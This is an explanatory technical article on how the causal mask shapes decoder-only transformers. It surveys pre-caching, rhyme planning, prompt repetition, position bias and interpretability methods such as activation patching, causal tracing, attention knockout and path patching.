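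"Back attention" adds a connection that the usual design forbids. After a normal forward pass, it lets a low layer read states from higher layers at all positions, and the model runs again with the result, which takes extra computation. In a test on adding two-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of a one-layer transformer from 83.8% to 93.8%, slightly above the 92.5% of a two-layer one. Adding it to layer 6 of Llama 3 8B and training only the new part raised accuracy on two-step questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. The lower figure is for the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from the training itself. In the Mozart example, though, the new connection had learned to bring information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" down to layer 6 at the last position, which is the route that would help if depth were the problem.

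### Work that a position does for later tokens

Each column ends in a prediction of its own next token, but training also favors computations in the column that serve other purposes. A researcher therefore may not be able to interpret a state just by asking how it helps predict the next token.

Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The error at position j depends on the states at earlier positions, because the attention heads at j use keys and values computed from those states. An adjustment that makes the state at an earlier position i more useful to j therefore lowers the total, even if it doesn't improve the prediction at i. Although the mask hides later tokens from position i in the forward pass, those tokens affect how training adjusts the weights that compute its state, so the model can learn what kind of information tends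 to be useful at later positions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out for the gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the weights:

gradient = sum, over all pairs i ≤ j, of the effect that the weights as used at position i have on the error at position j.

In a text with 64 predictions, 64 of these terms have i = j and concern a position's own prediction, while the other 2,016 have i < j and concern later predictions. Wu and colleagues measured both parts during the training of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. The part for the positions' own predictions was consistently larger, although it has far fewer terms.

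Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a state might be useful to later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position i because later positions will need it, even if it is irrelevant to the prediction at i. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token are also useful to later positions, so the model can help them without making its next-token prediction worse. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which removes the gradient terms that carry the loss at position j back to the computation at an earlier position i. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training does not adjust the computation there to help later predictions. The difference between its error and that of a normally trained model measures how much pre-caching matters.

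They first built a task in which computing values for later positions should matter a great deal. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The model must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. A two-layer transformer can do this well if each position computes the sine for its own number in the first layer, where it has no immediate use, so that later positions only have to add up the results. The normally trained model learned to do this. With the switch on 30% of the time, its scaled error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Even with the switch on only 1% of the time, when about nine in ten of the stored sines are never needed, the error was 0.096 for the normally trained model and 1.10 for the myopic one.

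On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only its own next tokens while it read earlier states from the normal model, and its loss was 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore raised the normal model's next-token loss by only about 0.02.

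The results were different for arithmetic. When the same small architecture multiplied a seven-digit number by a four-digit one, it got 96% right after normal training and 60% after myopic training. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the normal model, which could use the added positions for computation, but made the myopic model worse. On ordinary text, the gap between the two kinds of training grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both kinds of training started from normally trained weights, however, so we can't compare these gaps directly with the 0.12 for GPT-2. Since 2.8 billion parameters is small today, we also can't tell from this trend how much pre-caching happens in the largest models.

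Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to interpret, because everything computed at a position would serve that position's own next-token prediction. In a normally trained model, a state can also serve predictions at later positions, so a researcher may have to look at what those positions do with it to explain it.

### Where the training signal comes from

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal further. For any chosen state, they split the gradient into three parts that add up exactly to the full gradient. The direct part comes from the error at the state's own position and passes through the state. The pre-cached part comes from errors at later positions and also passes through the state. The shared part does not pass through the state, but it can still change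 it because the model uses the same weights at every position. A feature that helps predict the next token in one place will therefore also appear in places where it does not help.

This third part affects how to interpret the earlier results, because myopic training removes only the pre-cached part. A feature that survives it may be useful for the next token at that position, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis assumes, or it may be there only because it is useful elsewhere.

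Rofin and colleagues tested for such features in transformers trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that these models represent the state of the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The pre-cached and shared parts both improved how well the model represented those squares, while the direct part had no measurable effect. The signal from other positions thus explains why the model represents these squares at all, and the lack of a direct effect explains why it represents them less well than squares that matter for the next move.

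In tiny language models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. That gap is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although these models were smaller. The texts and training set-ups differed, so model size is not the only thing that determines how much pre-caching matters. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations formed about equally well without pre-caching, but a feature for how far into the story a passage came depended on it more.

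Rofin and colleagues could not retrain a large model, so for Gemma 2 2B they estimated the balance from the finished network. They removed one feature at a time and compared the change in the next prediction with the changes in later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state. The features that mattered most for later predictions were the ones the map used least. They take this as strong evidence that the ability to predict later tokens comes from breadcrumbs. But preparing for later positions differs from predicting later words. In the sine task, for example, the stored values are essential to later outputs, but no single value is enough to predict an output. The result therefore does not rule out that the model prepares information for later in some other form.

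How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's states before an output contain about the outputs that follow. In one setting, the states contained information mainly about the next few tokens, but in a task that required more foresight, the amount of information about later tokens stayed high.

### Planning a rhyme

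The clearest case of a model preparing a specific later word comes from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the Dallas example. Asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The sound of "it" at the end of the first line had activated features for the rhyme, which then activated the candidate words. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

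In the grid, the line break's column contains information about a word several positions later, although its own next token is "His". The position before "rabbit" can read that information through attention. To check that it did, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probabilities for the couplet's last word when done at the line break, but had no effect at other positions. Because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have mattered, but adding "green" elsewhere could have changed the probabilities and did not.

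This case shows that a position can work on more than its own next token, but not how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the others or their method missed it. The method replaces part of the model with an approximation that is easier to read, and it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku, so the finding is probably not unique to one model.

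The experiment also doesn't show why training put the "rabbit" feature at the line break. The cause may be pre-caching, in which a training signal from the rhyme word reaches back to the earlier position. But the "green" feature is also active at the word "green" in many other contexts, so these features have other uses, and the shared weights may have contributed. Separating these explanations would require following the gradient through training, as Rofin and colleagues did for their small models.

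## Costs and side effects of seeing only the past

If a prompt gives a passage first and a question about it second, the prefix property means the model processes the passage without any information from the question. The question's columns can attend to all of the passage's states, but any search, count or comparison that depends on the question has to happen in those columns or later ones.

### Repeating the prompt

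One remedy is to enter the text twice. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) used this to compute embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole sentence. One way to compute an embedding is to average the model's states over the sentence. In "The keys to the piano", however, the state above "keys" contains no information from "piano", which comes later. Springer and colleagues put the sentence into the prompt twice, with an instruction to rewrite it, and used only the states of the second copy. There the state above "keys" can include information from "piano" in the first copy, and the resulting embeddings were better.

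Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried the same thing with ordinary prompts in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. In February and March 2025, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and two list exercises of their own. Repeating the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and task, and significantly lowered it in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant gains in 70 tests, and about as many losses.

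In one list task, the prompt gives 50 names, followed by a question asking for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. The columns for the first list contain no information about which name is needed, but the second list comes after the first copy of the question, so its columns can use it. On the multiple-choice tasks, the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question than after it, which also fits this explanation. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length brought no improvement, so the extra length alone was not the cause.

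Repetition made little difference when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, winning 5 of 28 comparisons, losing one and tying the rest. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because a model's reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, which already gives it a second copy of them. Many current models reason before they answer, so the large gains of early 2025 may not carry over to them.

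Repeating only the question doesn't seem to help either. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) tested this on three question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA, and found neither a gain nor a loss. The prefix property may explain this. If the question follows the passage, repeating the question after it can't change the passage's states, and if the question comes first, those states can already use it. Repeating the whole prompt gives the model a second reading of the passage, but it doubles the number of prompt columns to compute and cache. Leviathan and colleagues measured no extra delay except with the Claude models on very long prompts.

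### How the mask reveals position

Under the causal mask, the first position averages over one value and the tenth over ten. A model can use this difference to tell positions apart even without position encodings. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly, and its value is 1 at a special token that opens every text and 0 at all other tokens. Its output is then 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10, so an MLP can work out the position from the output. This works only because the values differ, since the average of identical values would be the same at every position.

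Haviv and colleagues showed in 2022 that decoder-only transformers can learn sequence tasks without position encodings, and attributed this to the mask. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri looked for position information from the mask in models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens, so a head should not be able to distinguish position 50 from position 100.

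The softmax brings the absolute position back in. If the score from i to j is some function f of the distance i − j, then

weight from i to j = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i, with Z_i = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i − 1)).

The numerator of each attention weight depends only on distance, but the denominator has i terms at position i. If the score falls by 1 with each step back, for example, the weight a position gives to itself is 1 at position 1, then 0.73, 0.67 and 0.64 at the next three positions, and levels off at 0.63. The first few positions are therefore easy to tell apart, but the weights at positions 50 and 100 are practically the same.

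To measure the signal, Ruscio and colleagues tested how much better distance and absolute position together predicted attention than distance alone. Adding absolute position explained only 1.4% to 1.8% more of the variation on average, nearly all of it within the first 25 positions. When they switched off the mask, this extra share fell to 35% of its original size in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B.

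The remaining signal has been traced to the residual stream. The first position can attend only to itself, so when every prompt opens with the same special token, the activations there are always identical and later positions can use them as a fixed reference point. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing this token's embedding removed 40% of the remaining signal at the first five positions.

The split between the two sources is uncertain. For Mistral, the remainder is 12% if one averages the signal over all heads before taking the ratio, but 66% if one averages the ratios of the separate layers. Ruscio and colleagues also say they measured the score before the softmax. The mask can't change any score in the first layer, yet removing it eliminated about half of the signal in Mistral's first layer, so they may have measured after the softmax instead. All three models were also trained with the mask, so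 they may behave unusually without it.

### The pull towards early tokens

The causal mask also gives a network uneven information about position. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained two-layer attention networks on a retrieval task in which the right answer always belonged to either the first or the last item. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the networks learned to favour the first item but not the last. Networks that also had a position encoding learned to favour both.

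They explain the preference for early items with a theorem about a simplified model. Each layer has a single head, and there are no MLPs, residual connections or position encodings. A layer replaces each state with a weighted average of the states below it and multiplies the result by a value matrix. If A₁ to A_T are the attention patterns of T layers, the product

P = A_T × … × A₂ × A₁

gives in row i and column j the share of position i's final state that comes from token j. The theorem has two assumptions:

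- The query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer.
- The product of the value matrices stays below a fixed size however many layers there are.

Under these assumptions, the first token's share approaches 1 at every position as the number of layers grows. A simple version of the proof has four steps.

1. The assumptions keep all scores within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every permitted token at least some minimum weight ε in every layer.
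2. Position 1 attends only to itself, so its state always comes entirely from token 1.
3. Let r be the largest share, at any position, that comes from tokens other than the first. In the next layer, each position takes at least ε of its weight from position 1, where this share is zero, and at most 1 − ε from positions where it is no more than r. The new largest share is therefore at most (1 − ε)r.
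4. After T layers it is at most (1 − ε)ᵀ, which shrinks towards zero.

Wu and colleagues also prove a sharper bound. The share of token j shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵀ, which falls faster for later tokens.

Take three tokens and let every position spread its weight evenly over the tokens it can see. After one layer, position 3 contains a third of each token. In the second layer it averages three states, of which the first comes entirely from token 1, the second half from it, and the third one third. The share of token 1 at position 3 is therefore

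(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61,

while token 2 has 0.28 and token 3 has 0.11. After three layers the shares are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and after ten layers token 1 has 0.998. Here ε is 1/3, so the bound for tokens 2 and 3 together after three layers is (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30, and the actual figure is 0.21. No weight in the example favours token 1. Its share grows because it has more routes to position 3 than the other tokens have, and each added layer increases the difference.

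Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the shares for even weights at any length. The formula gives the same numbers for three tokens. In a long text with H layers, a token at a fraction x of the way through has

(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

times an even share of the last position. With one layer this is 1 everywhere, so there is no bias. With three layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has 10.6 times an even share, and a token at the halfway point has 0.24 times.

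If every state ends up consisting of the first token alone, all columns become identical and the model can no longer tell the words apart. Mathematicians study this as clustering, treating tokens as particles that draw together from layer to layer. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) reports that researchers have proved clustering in simplified models of encoders but know less about decoders. Wu and colleagues proved it for one masked case, in which the cluster forms at the first token. They show that a sliding window delays this collapse but does not prevent it. In a prefix language model, influence collapses onto the prefix tokens as a group instead of the first token alone.

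### What the last position has to hold

The last position has to predict the next token from a state of fixed size, however long the text is. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) calls the resulting loss of information over-squashing, a term from research on neural networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph. Lee's example comes from Barbero and colleagues (2024), who showed that if two texts differ only in their last token, the model's final states at that position can become arbitrarily similar as the shared part gets longer.

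If a head weights all tokens equally, the last token's own value makes up 10% of the head's average in a text of ten tokens, but only 0.1% in a text of 1,000. The residual connection reduces this dilution for the last token because it carries that token's state upward at full strength. Information from earlier tokens can reach the last column only through attention.

But the last position needs to store only what matters for the next token, and it can read the earlier columns again at every layer. Trained heads also spread their weight unevenly. For one token among n to get half of a head's weight when the others have equal scores, its score has to be ln(n − 1) higher than theirs. That gap is 6.9 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million, so doubling the gap offsets a thousandfold increase in length. If scores can't exceed a fixed limit, though, a long enough text will still dilute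 any single token's weight.

Lee also describes a "runway" problem. The model can keep processing information from an early token in every later column, but it can process information from the last token only in that token's own column. In support, Lee cites work by Goyal and colleagues, who added learnable blank tokens for extra computation and found that they helped more at the end of the text than at the beginning. The padding test by Leviathan and colleagues is evidence against the problem, since its full stops also added columns after the prompt but didn't improve accuracy. The difference may come from training, because Goyal's blanks were learnable, while the models in the padding test had presumably not learned to use full stops this way. Lee's article has no experiments that could decide between these explanations.

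### Residual connections, position encodings and training

The theorem about early tokens leaves out the residual connection, which makes a large difference. In the three-token example, suppose each position's new state is half its old state and half the attention output. After three layers, the shares at position 3 are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, compared with 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 without the residual connection. The middle token now has the smallest share. Token 1 still reaches 0.90 after ten layers, so residual connections slow the collapse but don't necessarily stop it.

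*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the first token takes over depends on the sum of λ, the share that attention contributes in each layer. If the sum over infinitely many layers is infinite, as it is for any constant λ above zero, the first token takes over. If the sum is finite, every position permanently keeps some of its own token. Real models have a limited number of layers, so in practice the outcome depends on how much mixing they do in total.

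To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in each layer of models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and predicted how much each token influences the last position. They compared these predictions with influence measured from gradients, which indicate how strongly a small change in a token's embedding would affect the output. The error is the average distance that the predicted influence has to move along the text to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mix, and 0.09 with the measured λ.

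The pure form of the theorem describes trained models badly. The corrected version describes them much better, but it needs measurements from the trained model. For some models, its predictions used only the mask, the position encoding, the number of layers and λ, with no information about the text. The error was as low as 0.02 for one model with 30 billion parameters.

Position encodings often pull in the opposite direction from the mask. The models just mentioned use ALiBi, which lowers each score by an amount m for every step of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that after t layers of attention without residual connections, the token with the most influence lies about

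t / (eᵐ − 1)

positions back. With m = 0.8, that is about 8 positions for 10 layers and 82 for 100, so a deeper network looks further back even though every single layer favours recent tokens. Their result fixes the influence only up to constant factors, so the location of this peak is approximate. RoPE can have a similar but weaker effect.

Training does not seem to remove the basic pattern. Chowdhury measured influence in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and again after pretraining. In the untrained model, influence was already high at both ends of the text and low in the middle, and switching off RoPE hardly changed this U shape. The pretrained model kept the U shape and added sharp peaks, some at the boundaries between documents. These results come from one small model, but a researcher who finds that an early token strongly influences a prediction should still check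 how much influence that position has in an untrained network before attributing the effect to the token's meaning.

The U shape resembles a known weakness of language models. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models found a fact more reliably near the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. Duerinckx and colleagues prove that a toy model with a causal mask and a preference for nearby tokens produces a U-shaped curve if it isn't too deep. But for a text of N tokens, the toy model's retrieval score differs from chance only by an amount proportional to 1/N. Real models do far better than chance, so the toy model reproduces the shape of the curve but not the ability to retrieve facts.

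Influence also differs from accuracy, and neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that one determines the other. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data favoured both the first and the last items. If ordinary text also tends to put important information at its beginning and end, part of the weakness in the middle may come from the training data instead of the mask.

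## Tracing a computation from earlier to later tokens

An early token can strongly influence a prediction simply because many routes lead from it, so a measure of influence doesn't show how the model reached its answer. To find that out, researchers change a state or block a connection inside the model and see what happens to the output. The causal mask should make such experiments easier to interpret, for the following reasons:

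1. Information moves between positions only through attention.
2. It moves only rightward, from earlier positions to later ones.
3. A change at position i therefore leaves the states at all earlier positions as they were.
4. So a researcher can find where a piece of information enters the computation, when it moves to another position, and where the model uses it.

The design of a standard decoder-only transformer guarantees the first three statements. The fourth needs experimental evidence, because the mask rules out some routes for information but doesn't determine which of the remaining routes the model uses.

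### What the mask adds to the order of the layers

Causes and effects are much easier to trace in a system without loops. A transformer's forward pass has no loops, even in an unmasked model such as BERT, because the layers run in order. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) mentions two earlier studies that traced BERT's computations by swapping its internal states between inputs.

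The mask also orders the computation by position, so changing a token can affect only the states at that position and later ones. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", replacing "Needle" can't change any state above "The" or "Space", which leaves four columns where effects could appear. In BERT, which has no causal mask, they could appear in all six. For a change at a random position in a long text, the mask rules out about half of the columns on average, but for a change near the beginning it rules out almost none.

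Because of the prefix property, any information the last position gets from "Needle" must come from "The Space Needle". The state at "Needle" also stays fixed as the model generates more text. An unmasked model that reran on the longer text after each new token would produce a new set of states for researchers to explain every time.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one internal state with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with an example about landmarks:

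1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They should have the same number of tokens, so that the positions match.
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the MLP output at a certain layer and position, with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
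4. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for every layer and position of interest.

A common measure is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, scaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits on the clean prompt and trails by 2 on the corrupted one. If inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run makes the right answer lead by 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

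The second prompt is the control, and it determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that handle the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts won't show up, even if the answer depends on it.

Patching in only one direction can miss components. Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" into the column of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring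 the head's output alone does not restore the answer, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Corrupting the head's output in a clean run, however, does break the answer. The results are reversed when either of two components can produce the answer alone, since restoring one is enough but corrupting only one has no effect.

### Causal tracing and the recall of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They ran the model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the prediction wrong. The third run used the same noise but restored one state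 to its clean value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state contained enough information about the subject to recover the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states in the top layers at the last position also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. At the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last position.

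The causal mask makes the subject's last token a natural place for this step, since earlier columns contain only part of the name. But the method doesn't need a causal mask, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same two sites in models that generate text by diffusion. The role of the MLPs may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token.

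Causal tracing needs a control for the noise, because the model can still work out the subject if the noise is too weak. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and report similar results with other settings. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can recover the right completion when the noise is only slightly weaker than this. A second check is to replace the subject with another real name and see whether the same states stand out.

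### Attention knockout and the order of events

Causal tracing finds states that contain useful information, but not when this information moves to another position. To answer that question, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout, which Biran and colleagues later applied to two-step questions. It uses the causal mask's own mechanism:

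1. Choose a position i that reads and an earlier position j that it reads from.
2. In a group of neighbouring layers, set M_ij = −∞ in every head, as the causal mask does for later tokens.
3. Run the model and record how the probability of its original answer changes.
4. Move the group of layers up or down the network and repeat.

Blocking one token raises the attention weights on the others, because the weights must still sum to 1. The output can therefore change even if the blocked token contained nothing useful. As a control, researchers should block other positions in the same layers and compare the effects.

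Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Blocking the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") in earlier layers than the subject. The order was the same in prompts that named the relation before the subject, so word order doesn't explain it.

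They then decoded the state at the last subject token into words. In the higher layers, almost half of the 50 top-ranked words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. When the relation comes later in the text, as with "Mozart" and the names of his parents, the model can't select the right fact in the subject's column. When an attention layer at the last position produced the right answer as its top word, that answer ranked, on average, only about 1,000th among the words decoded from the subject's state.

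This account identifies where the information enters, when it moves and where the model uses it, but it doesn't cover every case. An attention layer produced the answer as its top word in 68% of prompts. Decoding states into words is also only approximate, especially in early layers.

### Induction heads

When GPT-2 reads "N" at the start of a text, it considers continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it strongly favours "athan". This is an instance of the pattern A B … A, where the model predicts that B will follow A again. Elhage and colleagues explained it by two attention heads that work in sequence:

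1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at B ("athan") attends one position back. It writes into B's column that the token before was A ("N").
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A has a query that matches the key "preceded by A". It therefore attends to B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises its logit as the next token.

A single attention layer can't complete the pattern A B … A with B for arbitrary tokens. In the first layer, the key at B depends only on B and its position, so a head at the second A can't use that key to identify B as the token that followed the first A. The head could attend to the first A instead, because the tokens match, but the value there contains only A, and the mask prevents any later layer from adding B to that column. The information that A preceded B therefore has to move right into B's column, where only a later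 attention layer can use it.

A model could also store the position of the first A at the second A, then attend to the token right after the first A, but this again takes two layers. One-layer models can learn fixed combinations such as "keep … in mind", but an induction head can also continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes everything that comes after the patched component. If patching a first-layer head alters the answer, it may have acted through an induction head, through some other head, or directly on the output. Path patching separates these possibilities by letting the change reach only one chosen component:

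1. Run the model on the original text and on a second text, and save both sets of activations.
2. Choose a sender, such as a first-layer head, and a receiver, such as the key of an induction head.
3. Compute the receiver's input from the original run, but use the sender's output from the second text. Keep the other attention heads at their original values, so that the change can't take a detour through them.
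4. Recompute everything that depends on the receiver and measure the change in the output.

The second text must lack the information in question but otherwise be as similar as possible to the first. The paths that an explanation leaves out may also matter, so one needs to compare their effects with a baseline.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the account of induction heads in this way. They used a model with two attention layers of eight heads each, no MLPs, and 100,000 passages of web text. For every path that the account called unimportant, they took the input from an unrelated passage. If the account were complete, the model's loss on each token would stay the same. They scored it by

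share explained = 1 − (average change in loss under the account / average change if the induction heads get only unrelated input).

The simple account explained 28.2%. This rose to 48.6% when the researchers allowed for other first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and to 55.2% when they also allowed for matching up to three preceding tokens. Finally, they found that one of the two induction heads also copies words that tend to recur in a text, whatever came before them. Adding those paths brought the score to 73.5%.

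This is a demanding test, because increases and decreases in loss on different tokens can't cancel out. Even so, the textbook explanation covered less than a third of what two heads did in a very small model. Although the mask and the order of the layers had already limited the possible paths, finding the rest of the explanation took several rounds of experiments.

### The indirect-object circuit

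Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had earlier used path patching to study a whole task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

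For the second text, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice. They started at the output and worked backwards, looking for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, whose main steps are:

- At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Others detect it through an induction mechanism, by attending to "went", the word after the first "John".
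- At the final "to", heads in the middle layers read this information from the second "John". They change the queries of later heads so that these avoid the repeated name.
- Also at "to", "name mover" heads in higher layers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Most of the information passed along was about position. Changing the position that the heads at the second "John" recorded had at least 88% as much effect as patching the heads that read it, while changing only the name had less than 8% as much.

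To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names. They used averages because setting the outputs to zero had given noisy results, perhaps since later components rely on a typical nonzero input. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's lead for the right name over the wrong one.

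If the model avoids repeated names, as the circuit implies, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it wrongly answer "John" more often. With that sentence added, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the prediction was specific and could have been wrong.

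### Knockout in multimodal models

Since 2025, many researchers have applied attention knockout to models that process images, video or sound along with text. The image or video usually comes before the question, so the mask prevents the question from changing the image or video states. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2026) studied questions about the order of events in videos. Blocking attention between video frames in the first half of the layers led to wrong or even opposite answers. In the middle layers, information moved from the video to the question, and then from the question to the last position. They used these results to decide which connections to remove, and one 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well without 58% of its attention connections.

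*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses knockout to test predictions made in advance. It blocks all attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If the question's columns normally take over the visual information, the block should leave more of it in the image's columns. *From Vision to Language* (2026) similarly blocks text positions from attending to video.

There is no standard number of layers to block. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) uses groups of nine, while *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses groups of three and reports that other sizes give similar results. Testing other sizes is important because blocking a larger group is more likely to stop the information but shows less precisely when it moves.

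Knockout experiments can also show when attention weights are misleading. In the audio-visual models studied in *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), the last position's attention to video rises sharply at layer 31, but no audio or visual information reaches the prediction through the late layers.

### Routes that a knockout leaves open

Only attention moves information between positions, but blocking the direct connection between two positions may not stop it, because information can also pass through positions in between. In the earlier example with 12 layers, blocking the direct connection in every layer removes only 12 of the 352,716 routes. When information travels from a video to the answer through the question, the last position may still depend on the video even if blocking the direct connection between them has no effect.

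Geva and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since information may already have moved in layers below the blocked ones. They blocked several layers at once to reduce this leakage. They also point out that if removing a connection damages the answer, that connection is important even if some information gets around it, so a large effect is more informative than the lack of one.

A researcher can block every route by preventing all later positions from attending to the token. But this shows only that the model depends on the token, not which route the information takes.

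Parallel routes can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine several identical components that decide an output by majority vote. An explanation that includes only a majority of them gets a perfect score, because the others can't change the result. Their method tests whether a set of paths is enough to produce the behaviour, so a set that passes may leave out other paths the model uses.

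### Self-repair

Later components can also complicate tracing by compensating for one that a researcher removes. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally copy the name had started to do so. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this.

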